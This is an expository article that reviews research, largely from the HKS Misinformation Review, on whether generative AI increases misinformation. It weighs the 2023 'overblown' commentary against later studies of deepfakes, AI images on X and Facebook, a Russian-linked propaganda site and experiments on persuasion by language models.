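# Generative AI and Misinformation in the HKS Misinformation Review

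## The journal and its 2023 argument that the fears were overblown

Generative AI is software that produces new text, images, audio or video from patterns learned in training data. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, made it familiar to the public, and within months journalists, AI researchers and politicians were warning that it would fill public life with convincing falsehoods. In October 2023, Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) examined these worries one by one in *Misinformation reloaded* and called them "overblown", arguing that they went well beyond the evidence. The commentary appeared in the HKS Misinformation Review, an academic journal at Harvard that has since published several studies relevant to the dispute.

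Misinformation is false or misleading information, whether or not anyone means to deceive with it. The HKS Misinformation Review uses the word in this broad sense, and its *Author Guidelines* extend it to "decontextualized truths." Disinformation is misinformation spread with intent to deceive. Synthetic media are images, audio or video that AI has made or substantially altered, and a deepfake is synthetic media that shows a real person saying or doing something they did not. A cheapfake is media that misleads without AI, for example through cropping or a false caption.

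### A fast journal and its review policy

The Shorenstein Center on Media, Politics and Public Policy, part of the Harvard Kennedy School, publishes the journal. The first issue came out on 14 January 2020, and the center's *Announcing the HKS Misinformation Review* (2020) promised "fast review". According to the journal's *About Us*, the editors aim to publish articles within one to three months of the start of peer review and to reach journalists, technologists, policymakers and educators as well as researchers. Articles are free to read and short. Research articles run to about 3,000 words, research notes (for more preliminary findings) to 2,500 and commentaries to 2,000.

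At least two reviewers, who do not know the authors' names, assess every research article and research note. Under the HKS Misinformation Review's *Editorial Policies*, commentaries usually go without peer review, though the editors may send one out at their discretion, particularly if it contains technical information. They may have done so with the commentary *Misinformation reloaded* (2023), which the University of Oxford's repository lists as "Peer reviewed". The commentary's lack of new data matters more for judging its argument. It interprets existing studies, so it can be no stronger than those studies and the reasoning that connects them.

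### The authors and the alarm of 2023

Felix Simon was then a doctoral researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, Sacha Altay was an experimental psychologist at the University of Zurich, and Hugo Mercier worked at the Institut Jean Nicod in Paris. Mercier had already argued in his book *Not Born Yesterday* that people are not gullible by default, as Freethink's *Hugo Mercier says we've been misinformed about misinformation* recounts, and Altay had already published on why people overrate the danger of misinformation. The commentary relies on this earlier work for several of its premises.

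They were responding to headlines that spoke of a "misinformation nightmare" and a "tech-enabled Armageddon". Academics were worried too, in more measured terms. *Generative AI and the Future of Elections* (Alvarez, Eberhardt and Linegar, 2023), a policy brief from the California Institute of Technology, warned that realistic and "hyper-targeted" falsehoods could mislead registered voters in 2024. *Why They're Worried* (2023) draws on interviews with people who had signed that spring's open letter calling for a pause in AI development, several of whom placed AI-driven misinformation among the field's most urgent risks. The public broadly agreed. In a poll reported in the Associated Press' *Most adults think AI will add to election misinformation in 2024*, 58% of US adults expected AI tools to add to election misinformation.

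Hany Farid, who analyses deepfakes at the University of California, Berkeley, had also dissented before the commentary appeared. In an interview that The Star covered twelve days earlier in *People are disinformation's biggest problem, not AI, experts say* (2023), he blamed politicians, media outlets and the internet for stoking distrust. The commentary came out shortly before the British government hosted an AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. In its press release, *Fears about the impact of Generative AI on misinformation are overblown*, Simon (2023) hoped to bring "healthy scepticism" to the debate about regulation.

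### Four worries, three answers

The commentary sorts the fears into four kinds, each with a mechanism and a presumed harm.

| Worry | Why generative AI would bring it about | Presumed harm |
|---|---|---|
| More misinformation | Anyone can produce it at scale for little or no money | Ill-intentioned actors drown out facts or sow confusion |
| Better misinformation | Fakes become more plausible and harder to debunk | False beliefs spread, or people lose trust in all news |
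| Personalized misinformation | Content can match each user's tastes and preferences | Stronger persuasion, with the same results as better misinformation |
| False output nobody intended | Chatbots make plausible errors in the course of ordinary use | Users believe the errors and may pass them on |

Simon, Altay and Mercier argue against the first three worries. They hold that demand rather than supply limits how much misinformation people consume, that most people see too little of it for better fakes to make much difference, and that microtargeting (sending people different messages based on data about them) has small effects on persuasion. Under the second worry, they also discuss the liar's dividend, the advantage a person gains by dismissing genuine evidence as fake because convincing fakes exist. They argue that this tactic depends more on partisanship and trust in the speaker than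 on the technology.

They set the fourth worry aside as beyond their scope because chatbot errors varied so much from one version of a tool to the next. They still conceded that people with low online literacy would probably be misled, but saw no clear route by which the mistakes of well-intentioned users could spread and endanger society. They offered far less support for this judgement than for their judgements on the other three worries.

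The conclusion is narrower than the title suggests. The authors call the three arguments "at the moment speculative" and say that existing research points to "at best modest effects", though they do not claim there will be none. They expect journalists and fact checkers to need new practices, such as disclosing AI use and tracing an image's origin. They call regulatory efforts "laudable and required" if based on good evidence. They also warn that excessive alarm may lower trust in accurate news and draw attention away from other harms of generative AI, such as nonconsensual pornography and scams.

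They also admit that most of their evidence comes from wealthy democracies with competitive media, and write that they cannot rule out larger effects elsewhere, negative or positive. The whole field shares this gap. *Towards the study of world misinformation*, a later piece in the HKS Misinformation Review, warns against drawing global conclusions from online studies in a few rich nations. About the future, the three authors write that "time will tell". Two of them have since returned to the question. In *Don't Panic (Yet)*, Simon and Altay (2025) looked back at the 2024 elections and concluded that the predicted outsized effects did not happen.

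Whether a fear is "overblown" depends on which fear is being compared with the evidence. A modest effect is almost always enough to refute talk of Armageddon, but it is much weaker evidence against the Caltech warning, which requires only that some voters receive false information. A small average effect can also have a large consequence. Brookings' *Misunderstood mechanics*, which shares much of the scepticism about misinformation's past influence, points out that in an evenly split electorate, a factor that leaves the vast majority unmoved can still tip a very close election.

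The authors themselves state a second condition. They credit the rarity of misinformation in rich democracies to the work of journalists, fact checkers and other professionals. If they are right, their conclusion holds only as long as those professionals can keep doing that work.

### Is it a moral panic?

The commentary closes by placing fears about generative AI in "an old and broad family of moral panics" over new technologies. Such panics, it argues, may rest on the mistaken assumption that people are gullible. The authors attribute that assumption in part to the third-person effect, the belief that others are more easily fooled than oneself.

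The main support for this is a study by one of them, *People Believe Misinformation Is a Threat Because They Assume Others Are Gullible* (Altay and Acerbi, 2023), which ran two surveys of about 300 people each in the United Kingdom and repeated both in the United States. In the first survey, participants rated how dangerous they thought misinformation was, and then how well they, their friends and family, and people in general could spot it. The gap between participants' confidence in themselves and their confidence in others was the strongest and most reliable predictor of perceived danger, and doubt about distant strangers mattered most. In the second survey, participants who were more worried about misinformation were also more willing to like and share alarmist headlines about it.

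The study supports the commentary's claim about gullibility much better than its claim about technology. Altay and Acerbi recruited the participants for the first survey in February 2022, before ChatGPT existed, and asked about misinformation in general. They also tested whether people with negative attitudes to new technology worry more, as one would expect in a technology panic, but the link was weak and inconsistent.

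Even the third-person effect does not show that the worriers are wrong, because people may be overrating their own resistance to misinformation rather than underrating other people's. There is some sign of this with deepfakes. *Deepfake Labels Restore Reality, Especially for Those Who Dislike the Speaker* (2024) cites research in which most people failed to identify deepfakes even after a warning. Some of the worriers may also be right about others. According to the commentary, a small, very active group consumes most misinformation, so people outside that group are right to think that certain others are more susceptible.

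Yan, Morrow and colleagues (2025), in *The origin of public concerns over AI supercharging misinformation*, looked instead to the news for the source of the worry. The research firm Dynata surveyed 1,000 US adults for them in August 2023, using quotas to match the population rather than a random sample. In the survey, 44.6% said they were very concerned that AI "could be used to spread misinformation" during the 2024 presidential election, and 38.8% said they were somewhat concerned, a total of 83.4%.

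A person who expected a handful of fakes and no effect on the election result could honestly answer "somewhat concerned". Taken literally, the concern also proved correct, since in January 2024 New Hampshire voters received AI-generated calls that imitated President Joe Biden's voice and urged them not to vote in the primary. The 83.4% figure therefore does not measure belief in the catastrophe that the commentary rejects.

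Each step up a seven-point scale of exposure to AI news was associated with 28% higher odds of concern (odds ratio 1.28, 95% confidence interval 1.13 to 1.46). Of the seven news sources in the survey, only television stood out, with an odds ratio of 1.47 (1.03 to 2.11), and the difference was largest among people aged 65 and over. Among those aged 25 to 34, 81.4% of people who got AI news from television were concerned, compared with 80.3% of the rest (Yan and colleagues, 2025, supplementary appendix). Having used a generative AI tool made practically no difference (odds ratio 1.04, interval 0.86 to 1.28). Respondents who could name the latest version of ChatGPT worried somewhat less, but the difference was not statistically significant.

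Yan and colleagues write that news consumption "contributes to" concern, but a single survey cannot establish that. Worried people may seek out news about AI, and older people may both watch more television and worry more for other reasons. The researchers acknowledge the problem of age. They did not measure whether television coverage was negative, and they leave open whether the concerns were warranted.

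They were right to leave it open, because the source of a fear does not settle whether the fear is justified. Even if television caused the worry and a low opinion of strangers kept it going, the danger could still be real. A person who first heard about flooding from a lurid broadcast may still live on a flood plain, and would have to check the river to find out. But if worry follows television habits rather than contact with actual fakes, the number of worried people is weak evidence of the danger. That is a reason to discount opinion polls, though it doesn't measure the threat itself.

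The history of earlier panics gives the commentary a little more support. Altay and Acerbi recall headlines such as "Radio Threatens Culture", and a long run of false alarms is a fair reason to start with some doubt. But people tend to call a fear a "moral panic" only if it came to nothing, so a list of moral panics can't show how often fears about a new technology turn out to be right.

### What specialists think, and what they quarrel about

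People who work on disinformation mostly agree that there is a panic about AI, but they worry anyway. For *On the same page*, which the journal published on 3 March 2026, Weikmann, Wouters and colleagues (2026) surveyed 47 academics, 29 fact checkers and 16 journalists in Europe between January and May 2025. Ninety percent agreed that AI-generated disinformation will cause confusion about what is real and what is fake, and 69% that it will undermine democratic debate. Most also agreed that it is part of the moral panics that surround new technologies, while 33% disagreed. These views are consistent, because the public can exaggerate a real danger.

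Journalists were the most inclined to think that people will stop believing anything they see, at 5.81 on a seven-point scale, against 4.85 for academics and 4.62 for fact checkers. Fact checkers were the most confident in their own ability to deal with doubtful material. However, the sample is small and comes from a European network set up to counter disinformation, whose members have professional reasons to take the problem seriously. A newer survey, *Experts disagree on how to fight AI disinformation* (2026), has the same weakness. Its 54 specialists gave political video deepfakes an average threat rating of 6.31 out of 7. Both surveys measured expert perceptions rather than the effect of AI-generated content on an audience.

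The commentary has 63 citations and about 44,000 page views, by the journal's own count. Yan and colleagues cite it as one side of an unsettled dispute, and Weikmann and colleagues drew on it for survey items asking whether the risks are overstated.

The dispute is older and broader than generative AI. van der Linden, Ecker and Lewandowsky (2024), in *Misinformation is a threat to society*, argue that misinformation has clear and measurable effects and that playing them down endangers fact-based public dialogue. Pasquetto, Lim and Bradshaw (2024), in *Misinformed about misinformation*, object to how both camps frame the dispute. (Pasquetto co-founded the journal, and Bradshaw is one of its associate editors.) They say the field is stuck on yes-or-no questions, such as whether deepfakes threaten elections, and they want researchers to ask when and how misinformation affects particular communities.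 They also report that platforms had been shutting down interventions and cutting off researchers' access to data, which matters because the commentary's argument relies on healthy institutions.

Their sharpest point is about definitions. If misinformation means false claims from unreliable clickbait sites, the average user sees very little of it. If it also includes hyperpartisan content from mainstream outlets, the effects look much larger and extend across the whole media system. The commentary's answers to the first two worries both assume that most people see little misinformation, and whether that is true depends partly on how researchers define it.

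## Does cheaper production mean people see more misinformation?

The fear of more misinformation assumes that if false material costs less to make, people will see more of it. The authors of *Misinformation reloaded* challenge that step. Their claim that demand sets the limit rests on four premises:

1. Misinformation was already cheap and plentiful before generative AI, and much of it went unnoticed.
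2. Most people see very little of it.
3. A small, active group accounts for most of the consumption, and its members go looking for it.
4. Attention is finite, so only so many items can reach a large audience.

If all four are true, extra supply would barely increase how much misinformation people see, because those who want it can already find plenty and everyone else is looking at something else. The authors add that this demand is easy to meet, because consumers care less about a particular item than about the broad narrative it supports. Kapoor and Narayanan argue similarly in *Is AI-generated disinformation a threat to democracy?* that AI cuts the cost of making disinformation but doesn't change the real bottleneck, distribution.

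The Knight First Amendment Institute's *We looked at 78 election deepfakes* gives some support to the first premise. It analyzes AI uses that the magazine WIRED recorded in elections around the world in 2024. Half of the uses were not deceptive, and the deceptive items would have been cheap to make without AI. However, this finding covers only the cost of single items, and faking ten thousand photographs by hand would be expensive even though faking one is cheap.

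### How little misinformation do people see?

For the second premise, the commentary relies largely on estimates that *Fighting misinformation or fighting for information?* (Acerbi, Altay and Mercier, 2022) had compiled in the journal a year earlier. In the United States, misinformation made up between 0.7% and 6% of people's online news, depending on the study, and 0.15% of their whole media diet. In France, it made up 4% to 5% of online news and 0.16% of time spent online. Its share of online news was about 1% in Germany and 0.1% in the United Kingdom. For their own calculations, Acerbi, Altay and Mercier assumed 5%, near the top of the range.

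Most of these studies classified sources rather than individual claims, so they count accurate stories from a site known for falsehoods as misinformation and miss misleading articles in reputable newspapers. The estimates also leave out people's own posts, group chats and memes, so most would miss an AI-made picture posted by an ordinary account. They all predate ChatGPT, so they provide a baseline but can't show whether the share has stayed low since.

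Simon and Altay argue that consumers seek misinformation out, and cite research in which people with unfavourable views of vaccines were much more likely to visit vaccine-sceptical websites. They also note that conspiracy theories are easy to find online everywhere but are more popular in more corrupt countries, which suggests that local conditions matter more than access. This comparison is reasonable evidence that demand varies where supply is similar, but it offers little evidence about the case that raises worries about AI, in which supply grows while demand stays the same.

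### Where "20 to 100 times" comes from

According to the commentary, misinformation makes up such a small share of the news people see that its appeal would have to grow 20 to 100 times more than the appeal of reliable content for misinformation to outweigh reliable content.

Suppose a person sees 100 news items, 5 of them misleading. If reliable items become more appealing and the person takes in 1% more of them, that adds 0.95 items. Consumption of misleading items would have to rise by 19% to add as many. If only 1 item in 100 is misleading, the rise would have to be 99%. The multiple is the number of reliable items divided by the number of misleading ones, so it is 19 in the first case and 99 in the second, which the commentary rounds to 20 and 100.

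Acerbi and colleagues based a simulation on the same imbalance. Their 1,000 simulated people accept 60% of the reliable items they see and 30% of the misleading ones, rates taken from experiments. A "global information score" subtracts the number of misleading items accepted from the number of reliable items accepted, per 100 items seen. When 5% of items are misleading, people accept an average of 57 reliable items and 1.5 misleading ones, for a score of 55.5. Even if everyone stopped believing misinformation, the score would rise by only 1.5 points.

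The authors report that raising acceptance of reliable news by one percentage point, from 60% to 61%, does as much good as eliminating misinformation entirely. Calculating from the averages alone gives a break-even point nearer 1.6 percentage points. The difference may arise because the simulation lets individual rates vary around the average. Either way, a small gain in trust in reliable news has about the same effect as eliminating misinformation because people see so much more reliable news.

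The arithmetic is correct, but it supports a weaker conclusion than the commentary suggests. It compares gains in the number of items, and misinformation can gain fewer items than reliable news while still taking a larger share of the total. Suppose misleading items increase by 20% and reliable ones by 5%, a ratio of four, far below the required 19. The person now sees 6 misleading items, up from 5, and 99.75 reliable ones, up from 95. Reliable news has gained more items, but the misleading share has risen from 5% to about 5.7%.

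Misinformation's share rises if it gains proportionally more than reliable news. Simon and Altay themselves assume that cheaper high-quality production will help misinformation producers more than reliable publishers. The argument therefore depends on demand and attention, and the large multiple does little to support it.

An average can also hide concentrated harm. If twenty people read the same amount of news and 5% of it is misleading overall, each person could see five misleading items in every 100, or one person could see only misleading items while the other nineteen see none. The evidence on concentration points towards the second pattern, but in the simulation every item is equally likely to be misleading, whoever sees it. The model therefore leaves out heavily exposed people, who are the most likely to come across any additional misinformation.

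Acerbi and colleagues acknowledge the related possibility that a few falsehoods could do extraordinary damage. They reply that a piece of reliable information could counter each falsehood, and that accepting it would do as much good as the falsehood does harm. But this works only if the same person sees the correction and believes it, and they describe the heaviest consumers of misinformation as people who reject high-quality information.

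### What circulated on X and Facebook

Two field studies in the journal looked at AI-made material in circulation. *The spread of synthetic media on X* (Corsi, Marino and Wong, 2024) used Community Notes, through which X's users write and rate notes that correct posts or add context. It found 556 posts containing synthetic images or video between December 2022 and September 2023, with more than 1.5 billion views in total. The share of noted posts that contained such media peaked at just over 0.6% in March 2023, when the image generator Midjourney released its fifth version, then settled at around 0.2%. Monthly views fell in April but then grew steadily, because Community Notes was expanding and the number of synthetic posts rose even though their share did not.

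The total of 1.5 billion views is less alarming than it sounds, partly because three harmless images (one of Elon Musk, one of an imaginary Netflix restaurant and one of cats that concealed a message) account for about 208 million of them. The article's findings put the share of non-political posts at 59.3%, but its discussion of implications puts it at 77%, with no explanation for the discrepancy. A larger share of the videos, 58.2%, was political.

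A count of views is also hard to interpret without knowing what else people saw. The University of Pennsylvania's *What public discourse gets wrong about misinformation online* gives the example of content that reached many Americans on Facebook before the 2016 election but made up only about 0.004% of what they saw in their feeds.

The study of Facebook is harder to reconcile with the demand argument. In *How spammers and scammers leverage AI-generated images on Facebook for audience growth*, DiResta and Goldstein (2024) examined 125 Pages that had each posted at least 50 AI-generated images. The owners seemed to want money or a following rather than political influence. Spam Pages sent visitors to websites full of advertising, and scam Pages tried to sell products that did not exist or to collect personal details. One AI-generated picture of a kitchen got 40 million views and was among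 Facebook's twenty most viewed posts in the third quarter of 2023. Many commenters thought such pictures were real, and some congratulated a child on a painting when both were AI-generated.

Probably few of these people were looking for misinformation. Many had not chosen the source, because Facebook increasingly recommends posts from Pages, groups and people that a user has no connection with. Such posts rose from 8% of Facebook feed views in the second quarter of 2021 to 24% in the third quarter of 2023. The third premise is about readers who seek out dubious websites, so it fits poorly with users who open Facebook to see friends' posts and are shown a fake image of a kitchen.

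Demand still plays a part, since the recommendation system favours posts that people are likely to react to. But these people want a charming picture, whether or not it is real. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (2023) had already argued that people rarely ask to be misinformed but often want information that is cheap and useful for their goals, which propagandists can supply without being held back by the facts. AI-made falsehoods can therefore satisfy a much wider demand than that of a conspiracy-minded fringe.

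The 24% figure for Facebook covers recommended posts of every kind, most of which may be accurate. DiResta and Goldstein also chose Pages that posted many AI images, so their sample can't be used to estimate how common such images are in an ordinary feed. The University of Pennsylvania article cites research in which recommendation algorithms tended to push users towards more moderate content, which is evidence against the idea that feeds generally lead uninterested people to consume extreme material.

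Simon and Altay argue that "flooding" people with material from strangers should have little effect, because most people get their news from a few trusted sources. They allow two exceptions. The first is when people are unsure whom to trust or have little control over what they see, and a feed full of posts they didn't request reduces that control. The second is the data void, a topic on which search finds little reliable material, though even there they see no clear reason why AI content would outperform other content.

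A large study has since tested the premise about finite attention, though with ordinary videos rather than misinformation. In *Scale over Preference*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied one channel of a Chinese video platform with more than 400 million daily users, where about 30% of uploads came from the platform's own AI tool. Viewers preferred videos made by people. The platform's algorithm showed each AI video to fewer users than a comparable human-made one, and it reduced the exposure of new AI videos further when their supply grew.

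This is consistent with the commentary's prediction, but creators who used AI also posted more videos, which made up for the weaker appeal and brought their total views to about the same level as those of comparable creators who did not use it. If the same is true of misinformation, increasing its supply would attract some extra attention, but proportionally less than the increase in supply.

### Newer counts, and why they do not form a trend

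Later research on X has found a much larger role for AI. *Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media* (Drolsbach, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2025) analysed 82,076 posts from January 2023 to January 2025 that had received a note rated helpful. It used a language model to identify, from the notes, 6,024 posts that contained AI-made content. *The Synthetic Media Shift* (Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos, 2026) built a dataset called CONVEX from notes on misleading images and videos written up to January 2026.

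| Study | What the percentage is a share of | AI-made |
|---|---|---|
| Corsi and colleagues | All posts in the Community Notes data, June to September 2023 | about 0.2% |
| Drolsbach and colleagues | Posts with a note rated helpful, 2023 to early 2025 | 7.33% |
| Chrysidis and colleagues | Entries about misleading images | 16.3% |
| Chrysidis and colleagues | Entries about misleading videos | 12.8% |

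Nobody has measured the eightyfold increase that the table seems to show, because the denominators differ. CONVEX leaves out posts without pictures or video, which raises the AI share, and it counts each pairing of a note with a post, so a post with two notes appears twice. Noted posts are also ones that users noticed and thought worth correcting, so they don't represent everything on X. Drolsbach and colleagues acknowledge that this selection probably favours visible and controversial material. None of the three studies can show what share of an ordinary user's feed is AI-made or false.

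CONVEX provides better evidence of growth because its method stays the same throughout. The monthly number of notes about AI-made images and videos rose steadily and has recently risen faster, especially for video, with surges around the release of new generators such as Sora 2 and Veo 3.1. The number of notes about edited media stayed fairly stable, so AI fakes do not seem to have simply replaced older kinds of manipulation. Real images and videos with false captions still make up 60.2% of image entries and 75.6% of video entries. Most visual misinformation on X therefore still uses the cheapest method, as one would expect from the commentary's first premise.

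The spread of AI-made items fits the commentary less well. Chrysidis and colleagues called a post viral if its likes, reposts and replies put it in the top 1% for that month. AI-made images appeared among viral posts 1.56 times as often as their overall share would predict, and AI-made videos 1.25 times as often. Falsely captioned items appeared slightly less often than expected. Drolsbach and colleagues found that AI-made posts came from accounts with fewer followers on average than other misleading posts, but received 12% more impressions and 16% more reposts after adjustment for topic, media type and account size.

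Part of this advantage may come from how posts enter the data. A fake that nobody sees is unlikely to get a note, so AI-made posts that failed to spread are mostly missing. Those that did get a note got it later, which left more time for them to spread uncorrected. The median delay was 11.3 hours for videos, compared with 9.1 for false captions. AI-made posts were also about twice as likely as the rest to be about entertainment (19% against 10%), though politics was still their largest topic (39%). A language model rated 77% of the AI-made posts as having low believability, compared with 62% of the others. AI seems to have increased the reach of some misleading material, but most of that material is not very believable.

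### A propaganda site before and after AI

*Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) is one of the few studies to follow a single producer as it adopted generative AI. It examines DC Weekly, a website that posed as an American news outlet. The BBC and researchers at Clemson University linked the site to a Russian influence operation. Until September 2023, its operators copied articles from other sites and changed little besides the name of the source. From 20 September, they used an OpenAI model to rewrite articles with a chosen slant. The study dates the change using fragments of the model's instructions that were left in the published articles.

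Wack and colleagues compared articles the site published before and after the switch, using 22,889 from between April and November 2023. Daily output rose to 2.4 times its earlier level. The site had been unusually quiet for the two months before the switch, so the researchers used the busier period before that as the baseline to avoid exaggerating the increase. The site also covered a wider range of topics after the switch, and survey participants found the new articles about as persuasive as the old ones.

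This weakens the claim that generative AI has "very little room to operate". Copying articles had cost next to nothing, yet output still more than doubled with AI. The researchers cannot rule out that something else changed at the site at the same time. More importantly, they measured how much DC Weekly published, not how many people read it. The result is evidence that AI raises supply, but it doesn't test whether demand limits consumption.

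The extra articles may have been useful even without readers. Wack and colleagues think that most of the site's content was there to make it look like a real newsroom while it planted more than a dozen invented stories, largely about corruption in Ukraine. Tens of thousands of social media users, including members of the US Congress, repeated one of these stories, which claimed that President Zelenskyy had bought luxury yachts. The commentary's premises about demand and attention do not cover cheap text published only to make other stories look credible. It is unknown whether the AI-written filler helped the yacht story spread.

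### Does misinformation create its own demand?

The commentary treats demand for misinformation as existing before the misinformation arrives. Two of its authors, Altay and Mercier (2026), have since defended that view in *Misinformation is a symptom*, published in *American Psychologist*. They accept that misinformation shapes the form of a false belief, such as the idea that vaccines cause autism. But they argue that deeper problems, such as polarization and widespread mistrust, explain both why people consume misinformation and why they behave in ways that others blame on it, such as refusing vaccines.

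Tay, van der Linden and colleagues (2026), in *Misinformation is both a symptom and a cause*, reply that misinformation can contribute to social problems, which then make people readier to believe more of it. (In a 2024 Undark podcast, *Is the Misinformation Crisis Overblown?*, van der Linden and Mercier had already debated how common and how influential false information is.) Neither article is specifically about AI, but if Tay and colleagues are right, more supply today could produce more demand later, and a study of who consumes misinformation at one moment would miss that effect.

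Acerbi and colleagues had tested a version of this idea in their 2022 model. They let each accepted falsehood make further misinformation more common, and let each accepted piece of reliable news do the same for reliable news. Misinformation became prevalent only when its feedback was about 100 times stronger than that of reliable news, which they consider highly unrealistic. But they chose the strength of the feedback rather than measuring it, and they were testing whether misinformation would become prevalent, which is far more than Tay and colleagues claim. A feedback loop that raised misinformation from 5% of the news to 8% would not make it prevalent, but people reading the same amount of news would see 60% more of it.

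## Do realistic or personalized fakes change more minds?

*Misinformation reloaded* argues that although a professional appearance can make false content more credible, this probably matters little in practice. Photoshop has long allowed people to make convincing fakes. Producers may have good reasons to stick with crude ones, since a more realistic picture can be less appealing or seem less authentic. Journalists and fact checkers also struggle less with deepfakes than with cropped images and real pictures taken out of context. And because most people see little misinformation, most would not notice if its quality improved.

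The argument from Photoshop doesn't account for the skill and time that a good forgery used to take. Simon and Altay have since conceded that when a convincing deepfake takes minutes to make, many propagandists may see little reason to use crude fakes. They leave open whether the extra realism would make fakes more persuasive or just make them look suspiciously perfect.

### What realism does to belief

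Guo, Zhong and Hu (2025), in *People are more susceptible to misinformation with realistic AI-synthesized images*, studied what happens when people do see the fake. They recruited 212 people in the United States through Prolific, a website that pays research participants, and preregistered the experiment, meaning they recorded their plan in advance. Participants saw 20 true headlines with real photographs and 20 false headlines that the researchers had written to fit images made with the AI generator Midjourney. They rated how realistic and surprising each picture was and how strongly it supported its headline, then went through the pairs again and rated their belief in each headline from 0 to 10.

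For each extra point of realism participants gave an image, their belief in its false headline was 0.36 points higher. Each extra point of evidence strength was associated with 0.29 points more belief, while surprise made no difference.

However, the realism scores came from the participants, and someone who already finds a story plausible may see its picture as more realistic. To rule this out, researchers would have to pair one headline with a more and a less realistic version of the same image, and randomly assign participants to see one of them.

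A less prominent result of the experiment should worry a sceptic more. A separate group of 150 people, who rated the headlines without first examining the pictures, believed false headlines almost as much as true ones, with average ratings of 4.41 and 4.78. The stories were about animals, accidents, disasters and strange events, so participants had little background knowledge to help them. The researchers avoided politics and health, where prior attitudes would have influenced the answers. The experiment therefore offers little guidance on how a realistic fake would affect a committed voter.

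Corrections cut average belief in the false headlines from 4.14 to 2.13, and realism no longer predicted belief afterwards. This supports the confidence in fact checkers expressed in the commentary, although every participant in the experiment received the correction in the same session as the headlines.

The International Panel on the Information Environment (IPIE), a scientific consortium, has pooled 60 effects from 24 publications with 33,801 participants. According to the Social Science Research Council's *New Synthesis Report*, people rate AI-written text as more accurate and credible in recent studies than in earlier ones, while scepticism towards visual fakes has grown. *A Policy Playbook to Inoculate the Public Against AI Text Falsehoods*, by two of the panel's scientists (Valenzuela and Herasimenka, 2026), concludes that text is now the more immediate risk.

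This is compatible with the results of Guo and colleagues, because people can grow warier of images in general and still believe the most realistic ones. Valenzuela and Herasimenka describe how a former French ambassador to Israel shared an AI-generated video of missiles hitting Tel Aviv in March 2026. The trend comes from comparing experiments that used different materials in different years, so part of it may reflect what researchers chose to show people. Finding a text credible also doesn't mean that someone will change their vote because of it.

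### The Slovak election of 2023

The best-known claim that a deepfake decided an election comes from Slovakia. Two days before the 2023 parliamentary election, an audio clip appeared in which the pro-European candidate Michal Šimečka seemed to discuss electoral fraud with a prominent journalist. Both quickly denied it was genuine. Slovakia bars the media from discussing election developments just before a vote, so the clip spread when newsrooms were least able to rebut it. It appears to have circulated widely on Telegram channels that supported Šimečka's main rival, Robert Fico. Several prominent politicians shared it, though Fico stayed silent. Fico won, and *The Times* asked whether this was the first election "swung by deepfakes".

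In their commentary *Beyond the deepfake hype*, De Nadal and Jančárik (2024) describe as reductive the idea that a deepfake swung Slovakia's 2023 election. Much of the speculation relied on exit polls that had put Šimečka ahead of Fico. They argue that these polls probably understated Fico's support because his distrustful supporters were less willing to talk to pollsters.

The exit polls are even weaker evidence than this reply suggests. An exit poll asks people how they just voted, so the answers would already include any votes the clip changed. A gap between the poll and the official count points to an error in the poll and can't show that the clip persuaded anybody.

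De Nadal and Jančárik also list other reasons for Fico's victory. Pro-Kremlin websites had been active in Slovakia since at least 2010, only 18% of Slovaks trusted their government before the election, and many had tired of supporting Ukraine. Fico could therefore have won without the clip, but this doesn't rule out that it had an effect. More than half the population already believed false stories about election manipulation, and De Nadal and Jančárik find it hard to imagine "more fertile ground for the deepfake".

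To establish an effect, researchers would need to know how many voters heard the clip and how those voters would otherwise have voted. A survey of the same people before the clip appeared and after the election would help, if it recorded who had heard the clip. But the effect would still be hard to isolate, because followers of pro-Fico Telegram channels were more likely both to hear the clip and to vote for Fico anyway. Researchers could measure the clip's persuasive power by playing it to randomly chosen voters in an experiment, but that wouldn't show how many people heard it in 2023. Simon and Altay revisited the case in 2025 and still described the effect as unclear.

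De Nadal and Jančárik reject the alarmist account, but they also criticize the 2023 commentary. Its claim that few people see misinformation relies on studies of a limited range of countries, and researchers can't easily observe what circulates in encrypted messaging apps. They add that politicians are major spreaders of misinformation in Slovakia. One of Simon and Altay's main arguments about realism is that people judge a video more by who shares it than by how good it looks, and that AI can hardly make a source more trustworthy. In Slovakia, the forger didn't need AI to make the source more trustworthy, because well-known politicians passed the clip on.

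The liar's dividend is the reverse case, in which a politician dismisses genuine evidence as fake. The 2023 commentary gives more weight to partisanship than to technology here, partly because the tactic is older than generative AI. Donald Trump had already questioned the authenticity of the *Access Hollywood* tape by 2017. In 2024, a viral claim held that photographs of a crowd at Kamala Harris's plane were fake, although thousands of people had seen the crowd and journalists had taken their own pictures (Atlantic Council, 2024). Both the commentary and Simon and Altay's later essay cite experimental work by Schiff and colleagues (2023) as limited evidence that the tactic can help politicians. Evidence that a denial helps does not establish that AI makes it more effective. Testing that would require varying the excuse, with some participants told that AI made the footage and others that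 an editor doctored it. A small German experiment from 2024 by Weikmann and colleagues, which Simon and Altay describe, found that seeing a deepfake lowered the credibility people gave to all types of media, even after they learned that it was fake. If that suspicion lasts, denials may become easier to believe, but the participants saw only one short clip and the researchers did not follow them up.

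### Tailored messages and conversations

The commentary's main objection to the fear of personalized misinformation was that generative AI makes it cheap to write a different message for every voter, but no cheaper to get each message to the right person. It added that microtargeting had shown small effects that depended on context, and that language models held no direct information about their users. A footnote raised the possibility that chatbots could pose as people, form relationships with users at scale and then feed them misinformation, but called this "entirely speculative" and did not discuss it further.

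Their point about the information models have about people is now out of date. Simon and Altay report that by 2025, ChatGPT and Google's Gemini had begun to remember users' preferences, and researchers had shown that models could guess people's location and occupation from their Reddit posts.

So far, using personal data to tailor messages has added little persuasive power. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, gave GPT-4 data about each participant and had it write political messages in real time. The messages were persuasive, but the tailored ones were no more persuasive overall than the generic ones.

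A much larger project followed in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), published in *Science* that December. The researchers had 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom talk to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with political statements on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared their final ratings with those of a control group. They tried three kinds of personalization, the simplest of which gave the model the participant's initial opinion and the reasons for it. The other two trained models on this kind of information, along with details such as age, gender and party. On average, personalization made the conversations 0.43 points more persuasive (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no method added more than one point.

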